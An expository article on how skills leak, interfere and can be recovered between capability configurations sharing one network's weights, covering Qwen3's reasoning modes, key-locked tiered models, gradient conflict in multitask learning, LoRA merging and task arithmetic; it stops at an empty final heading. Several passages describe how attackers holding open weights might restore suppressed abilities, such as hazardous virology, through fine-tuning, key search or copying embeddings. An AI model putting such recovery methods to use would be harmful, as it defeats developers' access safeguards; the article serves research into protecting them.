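# Leakage between capability configurations that share parameters

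## What a capability configuration is and how leakage is measured

A single neural network can often run in more than one way. Qwen3-8B, a language model that Alibaba released in 2025, can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, or it can answer at once. On 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it gets 74% right with written reasoning and 17% without (Zhu, Liu et al., *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026). Both modes use the same weights, the billions of numbers that the network learned in training. Only the prompt differs. The prompt for answering at once has four extra tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), which form an empty reasoning block that is already closed, so the model goes straight to its answer.

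Alibaba's engineers built this switch deliberately. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how they took a model that already reasoned at length and trained it further on answers with reasoning and answers with an empty reasoning block, using a flag in the prompt to mark each kind. Smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, learned both modes from the outputs of larger ones. Running one model with both modes is cheaper than running two models. The gap persists in the largest model of the series, which scores 85.7 on the 2024 AIME with reasoning and 40.1 without.

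Each way of running such a network is a *capability configuration*. A configuration selected by text in the prompt is also called a *mode*. Because configurations share the same weights, training aimed at one can change another, and a skill can appear in a configuration where nobody intended it. A skill that a developer has tried to hide can also return. This matters most to developers who want to publish a model's weights but reserve some of its abilities, such as advanced virology, for vetted users.

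A network's weights are also called its *parameters*. Training uses a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and a *gradient step* moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, a very long run of gradient steps that train them to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter run on a narrower set of examples.

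### Ways to select a configuration

Besides prompt text, researchers have built at least four other kinds of switch between two configurations. These switches differ in how much the configurations have in common.

| Selector | What sets the two configurations apart | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | A flag, a password or a few template tokens | All the weights |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights that only one of them uses | The base model |
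| Module | A block of the network that runs in only one of them | Everything outside the block |
| Rearranged weights | The positions of some weights | Every weight value, and most positions |
| Reduced rank | How much of each weight matrix stays in use | Whatever the smaller configuration keeps |

An adapter adds trainable weights to a base model whose own weights stay frozen during training. LoRA, the common low-rank kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Two adapters on the same base model share only that model's weights.

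Configurations with separate modules can still share parameters. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) gives the thinking and non-thinking modes separate feed-forward layers, one of the two main parts of each block in a language model, but both modes still use the same attention layers, embeddings, normalization and output layer.

A configuration can also be selected by rearranging the model's parameters. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents Tiered Language Models, in which a secret key is a list of attention heads and single neurons to swap between layers. The swaps move about 5% of the parameters without changing their values. Without the key, the model runs in its public arrangement. Shuffling a finished model's weights destroys what it has learned, so developers have to train both arrangements together from the start of pretraining.

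Reducing the rank of a model's weight matrices produces a configuration contained in the original one. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, rewrite weight matrices as ordered sums of components and give users with low privilege levels only the first few. They apply ten levels to each of 84 matrices in a small Qwen3 model. This allows 10^84 possible configurations from one set of weights, and only a tiny fraction of them can be tested.

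### Leakage, interference and recovery

Suppose a developer trains Spanish into the keyed configuration of an English-language model, as El Feghali and colleagues did, and wants the public configuration to remain English-only. If the public configuration gets better at predicting Spanish text, the capability has *leaked*. If its English gets worse, that is *interference*, a loss of performance in one configuration caused by training or activating another. A suppressed skill can also be recovered. For example, the public configuration might show no Spanish until someone fine-tunes it on a few Spanish pages, and then become fluent much sooner than a model never trained on Spanish. Recovery differs from leakage in that it takes a deliberate attempt at *elicitation*, by prompting or by further training.

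In the experiment, the public configuration did not gain Spanish or lose English, so there was no visible leakage or interference on this task. These measurements do not show whether Spanish could be recovered from that configuration.

Leakage can also benefit users. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, and its accuracy in that mode rose from 17% to 43%, largely because the model had begun to reuse its thinking behaviour. A researcher who took this gain for a new skill would be wrong about what the training had done.

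### How a training step in one configuration reaches another

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of a single step, token by token, which describes the basic mechanism of leakage. The formula concerns one model and two inputs. It applies unchanged to a pair of modes, because the mode is part of the input. For other selectors, it must be restricted to the parameters that both configurations use.

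Let configuration A take a gradient step of size η on an input x, and let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to A's output. The step moves the shared parameters by −η · e times the gradient of A's output. When those parameters move slightly, B's output on some input x′ changes by the inner product of the movement with B's own gradient. Putting the two together:

Δf_B(x′) ≈ −η · e · ⟨∇f_A(x), ∇f_B(x′)⟩

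Both gradients are taken with respect to the shared parameters only. The inner product multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the weight changes that raise A's output on x also raise B's output on x′, and zero when the two outputs depend on the shared weights in unrelated ways.

For example, suppose A outputs (w + a)·x and B outputs (w + b)·x, where x is a pair of numbers, w is a pair of shared weights, and a and b are pairs of weights private to A and B respectively. All weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared error, and A takes one step of size 0.1 on x = (1, 0) with target 1.

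A's output is 0, so its error is −1. With this loss, the error is also the derivative e (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021). The gradient of A's output with respect to both w and a is x, so the step adds 0.1 × (1, 0) to each. It leaves b at zero because A does not use b.

| Input | A | B | A, with w frozen | B, with w frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
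| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without seeing an example, B has learned half of what A learned. B has also changed on (0.6, 0.8), an input neither of them trained on. It does not change on (0, 1), even though it shares w with A there too, so shared weights make leakage possible but do not guarantee it. Freezing w stops the leakage, but A then learns half as much from the same step. Freezing also does not affect skills that were already in w.

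Whether the spillover counts as leakage or interference depends on B's intended purpose. If B should output −1 on (1, 0), the same step moves its output from 0 to 0.1, further from the target, and raises its loss from 0.5 to 0.605.

For language models, Ren and colleagues approximate the inner product as the sum of two channels. The direct channel is strong when both predictions require pushing the same tokens up or down and the final internal states are similar. The other channel works through the geometry of the output layer and can link predictions that have few tokens in common. They tested the approximation by using it to match English exam questions with their translations into other languages. On questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the direct channel alone found the right match 49% of the time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and both channels together found it 63% of the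 time. The test measured retrieval rather than leakage, but it gives a reason to doubt that answering in different languages or formats is enough to prevent leakage between two configurations.

The formula is exact in the toy case because the output is linear in the weights, so the gradients don't change during training. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) states more generally that the table of gradient inner products, called the tangent kernel, stays constant for a linearized model. In a deep network, the gradient at one layer depends on the weights in the others, so the formula is accurate only for small steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) derives the remaining error, which shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter while halving the effect.

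The kernel changes over a whole training run. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that dynamics with a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". A fixed kernel is a better approximation for fine-tuning, which is short. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks under small learning rates, and cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned.

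The optimizer adds another distortion. Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to the history of its gradients. Suppose A's gradient is (1, 1) and B's is (1, −1). Their inner product is zero, so training on A with plain gradient descent would leave B unchanged. If the optimizer doubles the step for the first weight, the inner product becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and training on A changes B. AdamW also shrinks weights slightly at every step, regardless of the current example.

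Ren and colleagues call their theory local in time and test its predictions over longer training by experiment. In one test, they scored school mathematics problems by predicted benefit and fine-tuned the same small model on the top 5%. It reached 63.6% accuracy, against 61.0% for a random 5%. This small advantage suggests that the formula predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

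### Three tests for a hidden capability

The obvious way to test for leakage is to ask the other configuration to perform the task, but the test depends on what counts as a capability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define one as a measurable behaviour whose average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. By that standard, one failed prompt is poor evidence that a capability is absent. A score far below chance is also poor evidence of absence, because a model that is right much less than 25% of the time on a four-option exam must in some way be identifying the correct answer in order to avoid it. Vanagas and colleagues therefore give no credit for suppression past the chance level. Accuracy can also miss leakage that shows in how a model answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3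 models only partly suppress reasoning in their non-thinking mode, and words such as "wait" still appear in the answers.

A stricter test checks whether the correct answer can be read from the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This is usually done with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from those numbers. Vanagas and colleagues use a deliberately fake restriction to show why this test is needed. They take the unrestricted model and shuffle the scores of the four answer letters after the computation has finished. The model's exam results collapse, but a probe can still read the correct answer from its internal states. They call this kind of restriction a filter, and one that also removes the knowledge from the internal states a gate. They also prove that the internal test is harder to pass than the exam. If no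 probe in the chosen class can read the answer, and the class includes the model's own output layer, then the model cannot give the answer either. The shuffled model shows that the converse is false.

A probe can memorize its training examples, so Vanagas and colleagues fit the same probe to scrambled labels to measure how well it does by memorization alone. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't detect. Reasoning and similar behaviours have no single answer to decode, so researchers measure whether the internal states of one configuration move toward those of the other. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) found such a drift in models they had trained only in the non-thinking mode, and Zhu and colleagues detected one after a single training step.

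Neither test changes the weights, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. The strictest test therefore measures how much training it takes to restore the capability, and compares this with how much it takes to teach the capability to a model that never had it. Without the comparison, a result such as fifty steps to restore a skill can't be interpreted, because a model that never had the skill might also need fifty steps, or it might need five thousand.

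A *suppressed* capability does not show in the model's behavior, but the weights still hold it and restoring it takes little effort. A *removed* capability takes about as much effort to restore as it would to teach from scratch. Balasubramanian and colleagues draw a similar line between latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by steering the model's internal states, and absent ones, which require training. Thinking in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode is suppressed, since deleting four tokens restores it. The rank limits of Vanagas and colleagues are a subtler case of suppression. They largely pass the probe test but do not withstand further training of the weights, and the claims cover only users who are limited to sending queries.

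El Feghali and colleagues ran the relearning test in full. They wrote 400 invented biographies and trained a 180-million-parameter model until its keyed configuration could recall every one. They then simulated an attacker who has the weights and half of the biographies but lacks the key, by fine-tuning the public configuration on that half. They tested recall on the other half, because recalling the attacker's half would show only that fine-tuning works. For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to an ordinary model and to a tiered model that had never seen any biographies. All three learned the attacker's half at about the same speed, and after 100 passes through the data none could recall a single biography from the other half.

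So under this attack the facts behaved as if they had been removed from the public configuration, although they were still in the file and the key would have restored them. This is the right experiment, but it used a small model and a kind of secret that is easy to protect. One invented biography offers little help in guessing the next, whereas a skill such as a language has related parts, and recovering one may well help recover the rest. The result also depends on the strength of the attack. El Feghali and colleagues did not try a structured search for the key's swaps or an analysis of the internal states, both of which they list among the attacks a determined opponent could attempt.

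## Interference between tasks trained in one network, from 1989

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described *catastrophic interference*, now often called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns one task and then trains on another with the same weights can lose much of the first. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on fifty handwritten-digit tasks in a row. Each task scrambled the pixels of every image in a new fixed order and left the labels unchanged. After the last task, the network averaged 61.8% accuracy on the ten most recent tasks, although a network can learn any one of them almost perfectly.

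The forgetting occurs because the loss for the new task contains no penalty for harming the old one. Training on both tasks at once supplies that penalty. The standard reference for this approach is Rich Caruana's 1997 paper *Multitask Learning*. Joint training should also help the tasks, as Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, because a layer that several tasks share receives more data than any one task could supply and so should learn better features for all of them. Researchers expected related tasks to help each other and unrelated ones to interfere. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, thought that even seemingly unrelated tasks have something in common, because the same processes in the world produce their data, but also that tasks nearly always compete.

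### Conflicting gradients

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, looked for the competition in the gradients. Two task gradients *conflict* when their inner product is negative, so that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. This is the inner-product rule from the previous section, applied to losses. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that works against the other task:

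g_A ← g_A − (⟨g_A, g_B⟩ / ‖g_B‖²) · g_B

Suppose task A has gradient g_A = (1, 0) and task B has gradient g_B = (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6 and g_B has length 1, so removing the component of g_A along g_B gives (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48). This vector's inner product with g_B is zero, so a small step against it no longer affects task B. The same operation turns g_B into (0, 0.8), and the weights move against the sum, (0.64, 1.28).

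In this case the projection achieves very little. The plain sum of the original gradients, (0.4, 0.8), is shorter than the projected sum but has the same direction. A step against it also lowers both losses, since its inner product with each gradient is 0.4. If g_B is ten times as long, (−6, 8), the plain sum is (−5, 8), and a step against it makes task A worse. With projection the sum is (0.64, 8.48), and a step against it improves both tasks.

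Yu and colleagues argued that conflicting gradients do harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, because a step then improves the dominant task less than the gradients predict and harms the weaker task more. They proved that under these conditions, and with a large enough step, one PCGrad update reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary gradient update.

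Their experiments seemed to bear this out. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, one network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. With ordinary joint training, the network learned fewer than half the tasks in either benchmark. Separate networks eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the small benchmark and 15 million more on the large one. On an image benchmark with 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks.

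PCGrad leaves two tasks' gradients unchanged when their inner product is positive, because Yu and colleagues wanted tasks to help each other. For a developer who wants to keep a skill out of one configuration, that help is leakage. A method better suited to this developer would push the inner product toward zero whether it is positive or negative. Yu and colleagues found that a method of that kind performed much worse than PCGrad on their tasks.

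### The plain weighted sum, and a reply

Two studies in 2022 weakened the case for projection. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) again used Meta-World, training a network to minimize the sum of the losses, and stabilized the training with standard techniques such as a larger store of past experience and better scaling of rewards. With these changes, the plain sum matched PCGrad on 10 tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and a PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with 15 hours for the plain sum. On a face dataset with 40 attributes to classify, PCGrad was about 35 times slower because it computes a separate gradient for every task.

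Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's loss by a factor that changes from step to step. In the example with gradients of equal length, both factors are 1.6. In the example with gradients of unequal length, the factor is 7 for task A and 1.06 for task B, so the projection mostly increases the weight of the task with the smaller gradient.

If projection amounts to choosing weights for the losses, fixed weights might work just as well. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this on translation from English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French in the training data from 10% to 90% and plotted the two losses against each other. The losses from PCGrad and the other multi-task optimizers fell on this curve, so a suitable mix of data could reproduce any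 of their results. When the second language was Romanian, which had far less data, a 30/70 mix beat every multi-task optimizer on test sentences. Xin and colleagues suspected that earlier gains came partly from badly tuned baselines. In their runs, picking the learning rate from a coarse grid changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

Hu and colleagues replied with a proof about small linear networks. Suppose *k* tasks share a hidden layer of *q* units. Every task can reach its own best result at once if *q* is at least *k*, but the tasks have to compromise if *q* is smaller. They showed, for *q* = 1 and *q* = *k* − 1, that there are generally balanced compromises that no weighting of the tasks can reach. They then trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict three of the forces in a robot arm. The results of 100,000 random weightings clustered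 near solutions that favoured one or two of the forces, while an optimizer that looks for steps that improve every task found a balanced solution.

This does not refute the translation results, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that it does. A linear network with one hidden unit is far simpler than a translation model with 120 million parameters. The weighted sum remains a strong default, and *AutoScale* (2025) has since studied what distinguishes good weights from bad ones. The question is less settled for language models, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that the gradient remedies are still largely untested in reinforcement fine-tuning.

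### Many models in one weight matrix

Projection and weighting both look for one set of weights that suits every task. Cheung and colleagues instead stored a different set for each task in the same matrix. They assign every task a *context key*, a matrix C_k that can be inverted. To store K models, they multiply each model's weights by the inverse of its key and add up the results:

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹

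Multiplying the sum by one key brings back that key's model, plus whatever the others contribute:

W C_k = W_k + Σ_{i≠k} W_i C_i⁻¹ C_k

The simplest key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to the layer. Such a key is its own inverse. Here are two models with four weights each:

| | Weights | Key | Weights times key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (3, 2, 2, 2) | (+1, +1, −1, −1) | (3, 2, −2, −2) |
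| Model 2 | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | (1, −2, 1, −1) |
| Stored sum | | | (4, 0, −1, −3) |

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), model 1 alone would output 9 and model 2 would output 5. The stored sum gives 8 with the first key, 6 with the second, and 0 without a key.

The errors of −1 and +1 are the cross-terms. With random keys they average out to zero, and Cheung and colleagues treat them as noise. The variance of this noise relative to the signal grows roughly as (K − 1)/M, where K is the number of models and M is the number of inputs to the layer. For fifty models, the ratio is 0.38 when M is 128 and 0.02 when M is 2,048. The models can be trained while stored together. A gradient step taken under one key changes that key's model almost as if it were alone, and adds a little noise to the other models.

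The network with +1/−1 keys averaged 97.6% accuracy on the last ten of the fifty scrambled-digit tasks, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary network. With 2,048 units in each hidden layer, the network with keys barely changed in accuracy on the first task while it learned the other 49. Cheung and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then on four further sets of ten classes. With keys, it lost little of its accuracy on the original classes, while an ordinary ResNet-18 lost a great deal, even when each task had its own output layer.

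Cheung and colleagues do not determine how many models fit in one network. They expect the answer to depend on the architecture and the tasks, and the method assumes that inputs use only a small part of the space available to them. More general keys pack models better in small networks, but a full rotation matrix takes about as much memory as a separate network. The method also requires specifying which key to use. In a test on slowly rotating pictures of clothing, assigning a new key at each of 1,000 steps worked worse than using ten keys, since each model was trained on less data and more models interfered. Averaging neighbouring keys made adjacent models overlap and improved the result, so the overlap between keys controls how much one model gains from another's training.

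Cheung and colleagues wanted to prevent forgetting and did not test secrecy. Their method also allows permutations as keys, the kind of key El Feghali and colleagues later used to hide a capability.

### Network size and interference

The noise formula predicts less interference in wider networks, and translation experiments are consistent with this. Xin and colleagues found that computing a gradient for every task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. When they instead used the same time to train a deeper model, with 187 million parameters rather than 120 million, the whole trade-off curve between French and Chinese improved.

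Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measured the effect of size directly. They compared the loss of a model trained on one language pair with the loss of a model trained on several:

I = (L_single − L_multi) / L_single

A negative value means interference, and a positive value means the other languages helped. English–Spanish made up 15 million of the 75 million training sentences. Interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. It was gone at 176 million, and at about 700 million the other languages clearly improved Spanish. When Spanish had plenty of data, it hardly mattered whether the other language was French or Chinese. Model size relative to the data mattered far more, which fits poorly with the old expectation about related tasks.

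Relatedness mattered more in general language modelling. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Languages that shared a script helped each other more, or hurt each other less, than languages with different scripts. The help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return. The one-step rule does not predict this asymmetry, because under that rule two losses affect each other equally.

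Longpre and colleagues also put a price on capacity. Their fitted formula for the loss on each language is

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data per language. The exponent φ came out at 0.11, so extra languages do take up capacity. But ψ was −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less data of its own as others join. To serve four times as many languages without loss, a developer needs about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data.

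The same pattern appears in a small image experiment in *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025). Each network had to classify a digit and identify the matching training image. Sharing more layers between the two tasks helped a network with 80 million parameters but could hurt one with 4 million.

Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less when they learn tasks one after another. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small language models can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining, and that larger ones keep more. Larger robot-control models trained from scratch also forgot less, according to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). But *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off at every size, in which doing well on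 a set of science questions meant losing a substantial part of earlier abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most capabilities.

One reason for the disagreement may be the amount of new training. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in the Pythia family of language models fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. (A nat is a unit of loss, and each extra nat divides the probability the model gives the right token by about 2.7.) But all the models had the same training budget, so the large ones saw far fewer tokens per parameter. With a longer budget, the large models forgot too, and the paper calls forgetting at scale "deferred rather than absent".

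Leakage need not shrink with model size, even where interference does. In Shaham and colleagues' large models, the other languages improved Spanish, which would be a failure in a model whose Spanish was supposed to stay weak. But *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites a suggestion by Ramasesh and colleagues that pretrained models forget less as they grow because their internal representations of different inputs become more orthogonal, with less overlap. That would reduce leakage as well. Measuring interference alone cannot distinguish this separation from the kind of sharing that improved Spanish.

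### Parallel copies of one concept

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that models mostly failed to share what they learned between copies of the same task. If training on one task helps with related tasks, it should help most with an identical one. The researchers duplicated a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens up to eight times, so that the word "apple" had a different number in each copy, or *compartment*. They divided ordinary English web text evenly among the compartments, with nothing to indicate that token 500 in one meant the same as token 16,884 in the next. A model that learned the correspondence could learn English once and use it in every compartment.

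They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, mostly on around 131 billion tokens. More compartments slowed learning at every stage. A model with 42 million parameters and eight compartments took five times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 as the same model with one compartment. The final loss was also higher, which suggests that the models used capacity on redundant copies. In a 15-million-parameter model, the final loss was 3.93 nats with one compartment, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four.

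When Howe and Wingate started every compartment with identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network), the model learned as fast as with a single vocabulary, even though the embeddings were free to drift apart. So the architecture allows a shared solution, but training from the usual random start does not find it. In another test, the model learned English more slowly when a second compartment was filled with Russian or more English, but not when it was filled with random tokens, which supports the capacity explanation.

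An obvious remedy is to show the model that the compartments correspond. Howe and Wingate added "translation" examples, in which the same passage appears first in one compartment and then in another. The 15-million-parameter model soon translated almost perfectly, whatever the number of compartments. Its loss on ordinary text hardly improved with fewer than eight compartments but dropped sharply at eight, which Howe and Wingate call a phase transition. With strong weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero) and translation pairs in 75% of the data, the drop came at six compartments.

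The transition also appeared at 1 billion parameters. With eight compartments, the gap to the single-vocabulary model stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 nats when translation pairs made up at most a quarter of the data, and fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 nats when they made up at least half. With two compartments, extra translation data widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.24 nats.

A stronger remedy adds a second loss that pulls together the internal states for the same text in different compartments. Its effect depends on the number of compartments in the same way, again in the 15-million-parameter model. The gaps without alignment for six and eight compartments are calculated here from the share of the gap that alignment closed.

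| Compartments | Extra loss without alignment (nats) | Extra loss with alignment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.07 |

Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation for why two compartments should be harder to merge than eight.

Cloned vocabularies are artificial, so the researchers also tested more natural material. Models with 87 million to 620 million parameters, trained briefly on English and Chinese, did little better with a common vocabulary than with two separate ones. In another test, a 35-million-parameter model learned facts about 15,000 invented people. Trained on biographies alone, it recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. When the same facts also appeared as questions and answers, recall from biographies fell to 18.8% with a common vocabulary and to 51.5% with separate ones. Separate vocabularies therefore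 reduced the interference in this test, but they also stopped the transfer of facts almost completely. A model trained on one format with its own vocabulary recalled about 0% of the facts in the other.

Most of these results come from single runs of small models, and Howe and Wingate accept that the effect may disappear with scale. But they cite findings that large models, when answering without written reasoning, often cannot recall a fact in one language if their training data contained it only in another.

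Shared weights thus permit leakage in trained language models without guaranteeing it, as in the two-weight example of the previous section. Two compartments can use the same attention and feed-forward layers for a million training steps and still learn the same English separately, whereas the two modes of Qwen3-8B share a vocabulary and reasoning passes between them easily. A developer therefore cannot infer leakage from the number of shared parameters. The absence of leakage in ordinary use does not establish safety either, because someone with the weights of a cloned-vocabulary model could copy one compartment's embeddings and output weights over another's, and the second would gain everything the first had learned. By the definitions used earlier, a skill confined to one compartment is suppressed in the others rather than removed.

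## Adapters that share a base model, from 2021

A developer can also protect shared weights by never changing them, as LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it mainly to save memory and storage. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices and x is the input to its layer, the adapted layer outputs

W₀x + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, where r, the *rank*, is small, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing at first, and training changes only A and B. A weight matrix in GPT-3 can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has about 98,000. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 sharing one base model take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

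LoRA also seemed to solve the leakage problem. In the toy example with two configurations, all the leakage passed through the shared weights w, and freezing w stopped it. LoRA likewise freezes the shared weights, but in a full-size model. Switching off an adapter restores the base model exactly, whatever the adapter has learned, and two adapters trained separately cannot affect each other as long as only one runs at a time.

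The guarantee fails when several adapters run together. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that in one image-generation service, 20.7% of requests used one adapter and only 1.6% used several. But developers also *merge* adapters by adding them permanently to the base weights. The merged adapters can't be switched off, so they all act on every input, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than the original.

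### What one adapter does to another's inputs

Merging two adapters gives the weight matrix W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, worked out what this matrix does to h₁, an internal state that comes from an input to task 1:

(W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The part in brackets is what adapter 1 would produce alone. The last term is adapter 2's output on an input unrelated to its task, and it vanishes if A₂ maps h₁ to zero.

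Suppose each internal state has two numbers, A₂ is (0.6, 0.8) and B₂ is (1, −1). If task 1 produces the state h₁ = (1, 0), then A₂h₁ = 0.6, so adapter 2 shifts the layer's output by (0.6, −0.6). If A₂ were (0, 1), there would be no shift. But if task 1 also produces the state (0, 1), only A₂ = (0, 0) avoids a shift on both inputs, and then adapter 2 has no effect on task 2 either.

Zhang and Zhou collected internal states from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on real tasks. The states usually spanned as many independent directions as there were samples, so no useful A₂ can map all of them to zero. Their method, OSRM, therefore starts A₂ in the directions along which the other tasks' states vary least. Keeping A₂ fixed there hurt adapter 2's performance on its own task, so they let training change A₂, which moved by up to about 14%.

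On eight language-understanding tasks, separate RoBERTa adapters averaged 88.0. Merging ordinary adapters by a scaled sum lowered the average to 70.0. OSRM raised it to 76.6, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The worst case was a test of grammatical judgement, where the score fell from 68.8 to 18.6 in the ordinary merge and reached only 32.3 with OSRM.

### Task arithmetic and weight disentanglement

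Adding the weight changes from separate training runs also works without LoRA. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced *task arithmetic* in 2022. A *task vector* τ is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights θ₀ before. Adding several task vectors to θ₀, each multiplied by a coefficient α, should give a model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one should make the model forget that task. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is BA in each adapted layer.

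*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The smallest version averaged 48.4% accuracy on eight image-classification tasks. Adding all eight task vectors raised this to 71.4%, about three quarters of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. Subtracting a task's vector cut accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 63.4% to 60.7%.

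They called the property behind these results *weight disentanglement*. A model has it if each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. For tasks 1 and 2, with sets of inputs D₁ and D₂, this requires

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for x in D₁

and the same with the roles exchanged for x in D₂. On all other inputs the model must behave as it did before fine-tuning. The *disentanglement error* measures how far a model falls short:

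ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E_{x∼μₜ}[ dist( f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

The sum runs over the two tasks, and E is the average over inputs x drawn from task t's distribution μₜ. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. If adding the second vector changes 4% of predictions on task 1 and adding the first changes 7% on task 2, the error is 0.11.

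The measure counts a changed prediction as an error even if the new prediction is right. It therefore detects helpful leakage as well as interference, which suits a developer who wants to keep two skills apart. However, it does not test inputs that belong to neither task, so it can miss leakage there.

In CLIP the error was small when both coefficients were small and grew once they exceeded 1. A randomly initialized network lacked this property, so pretraining must produce it. Fine-tuning a linearized version of CLIP, whose output changes linearly with its weights, strengthened the property and raised the result for the sum of eight task vectors from 71.4% to 76.5%.

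Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, for a linear model, disentanglement means τ₂ has a zero inner product with the gradient of the output on every task 1 input. This is the formula for leakage from a single training step, with the step replaced by all of task 2's training. Ordinary CLIP is not linear enough for the formula to fully describe leakage. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the original task vectors to a linear approximation of the model, the eight-task average dropped to 57.1%.

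### How much damage merging does

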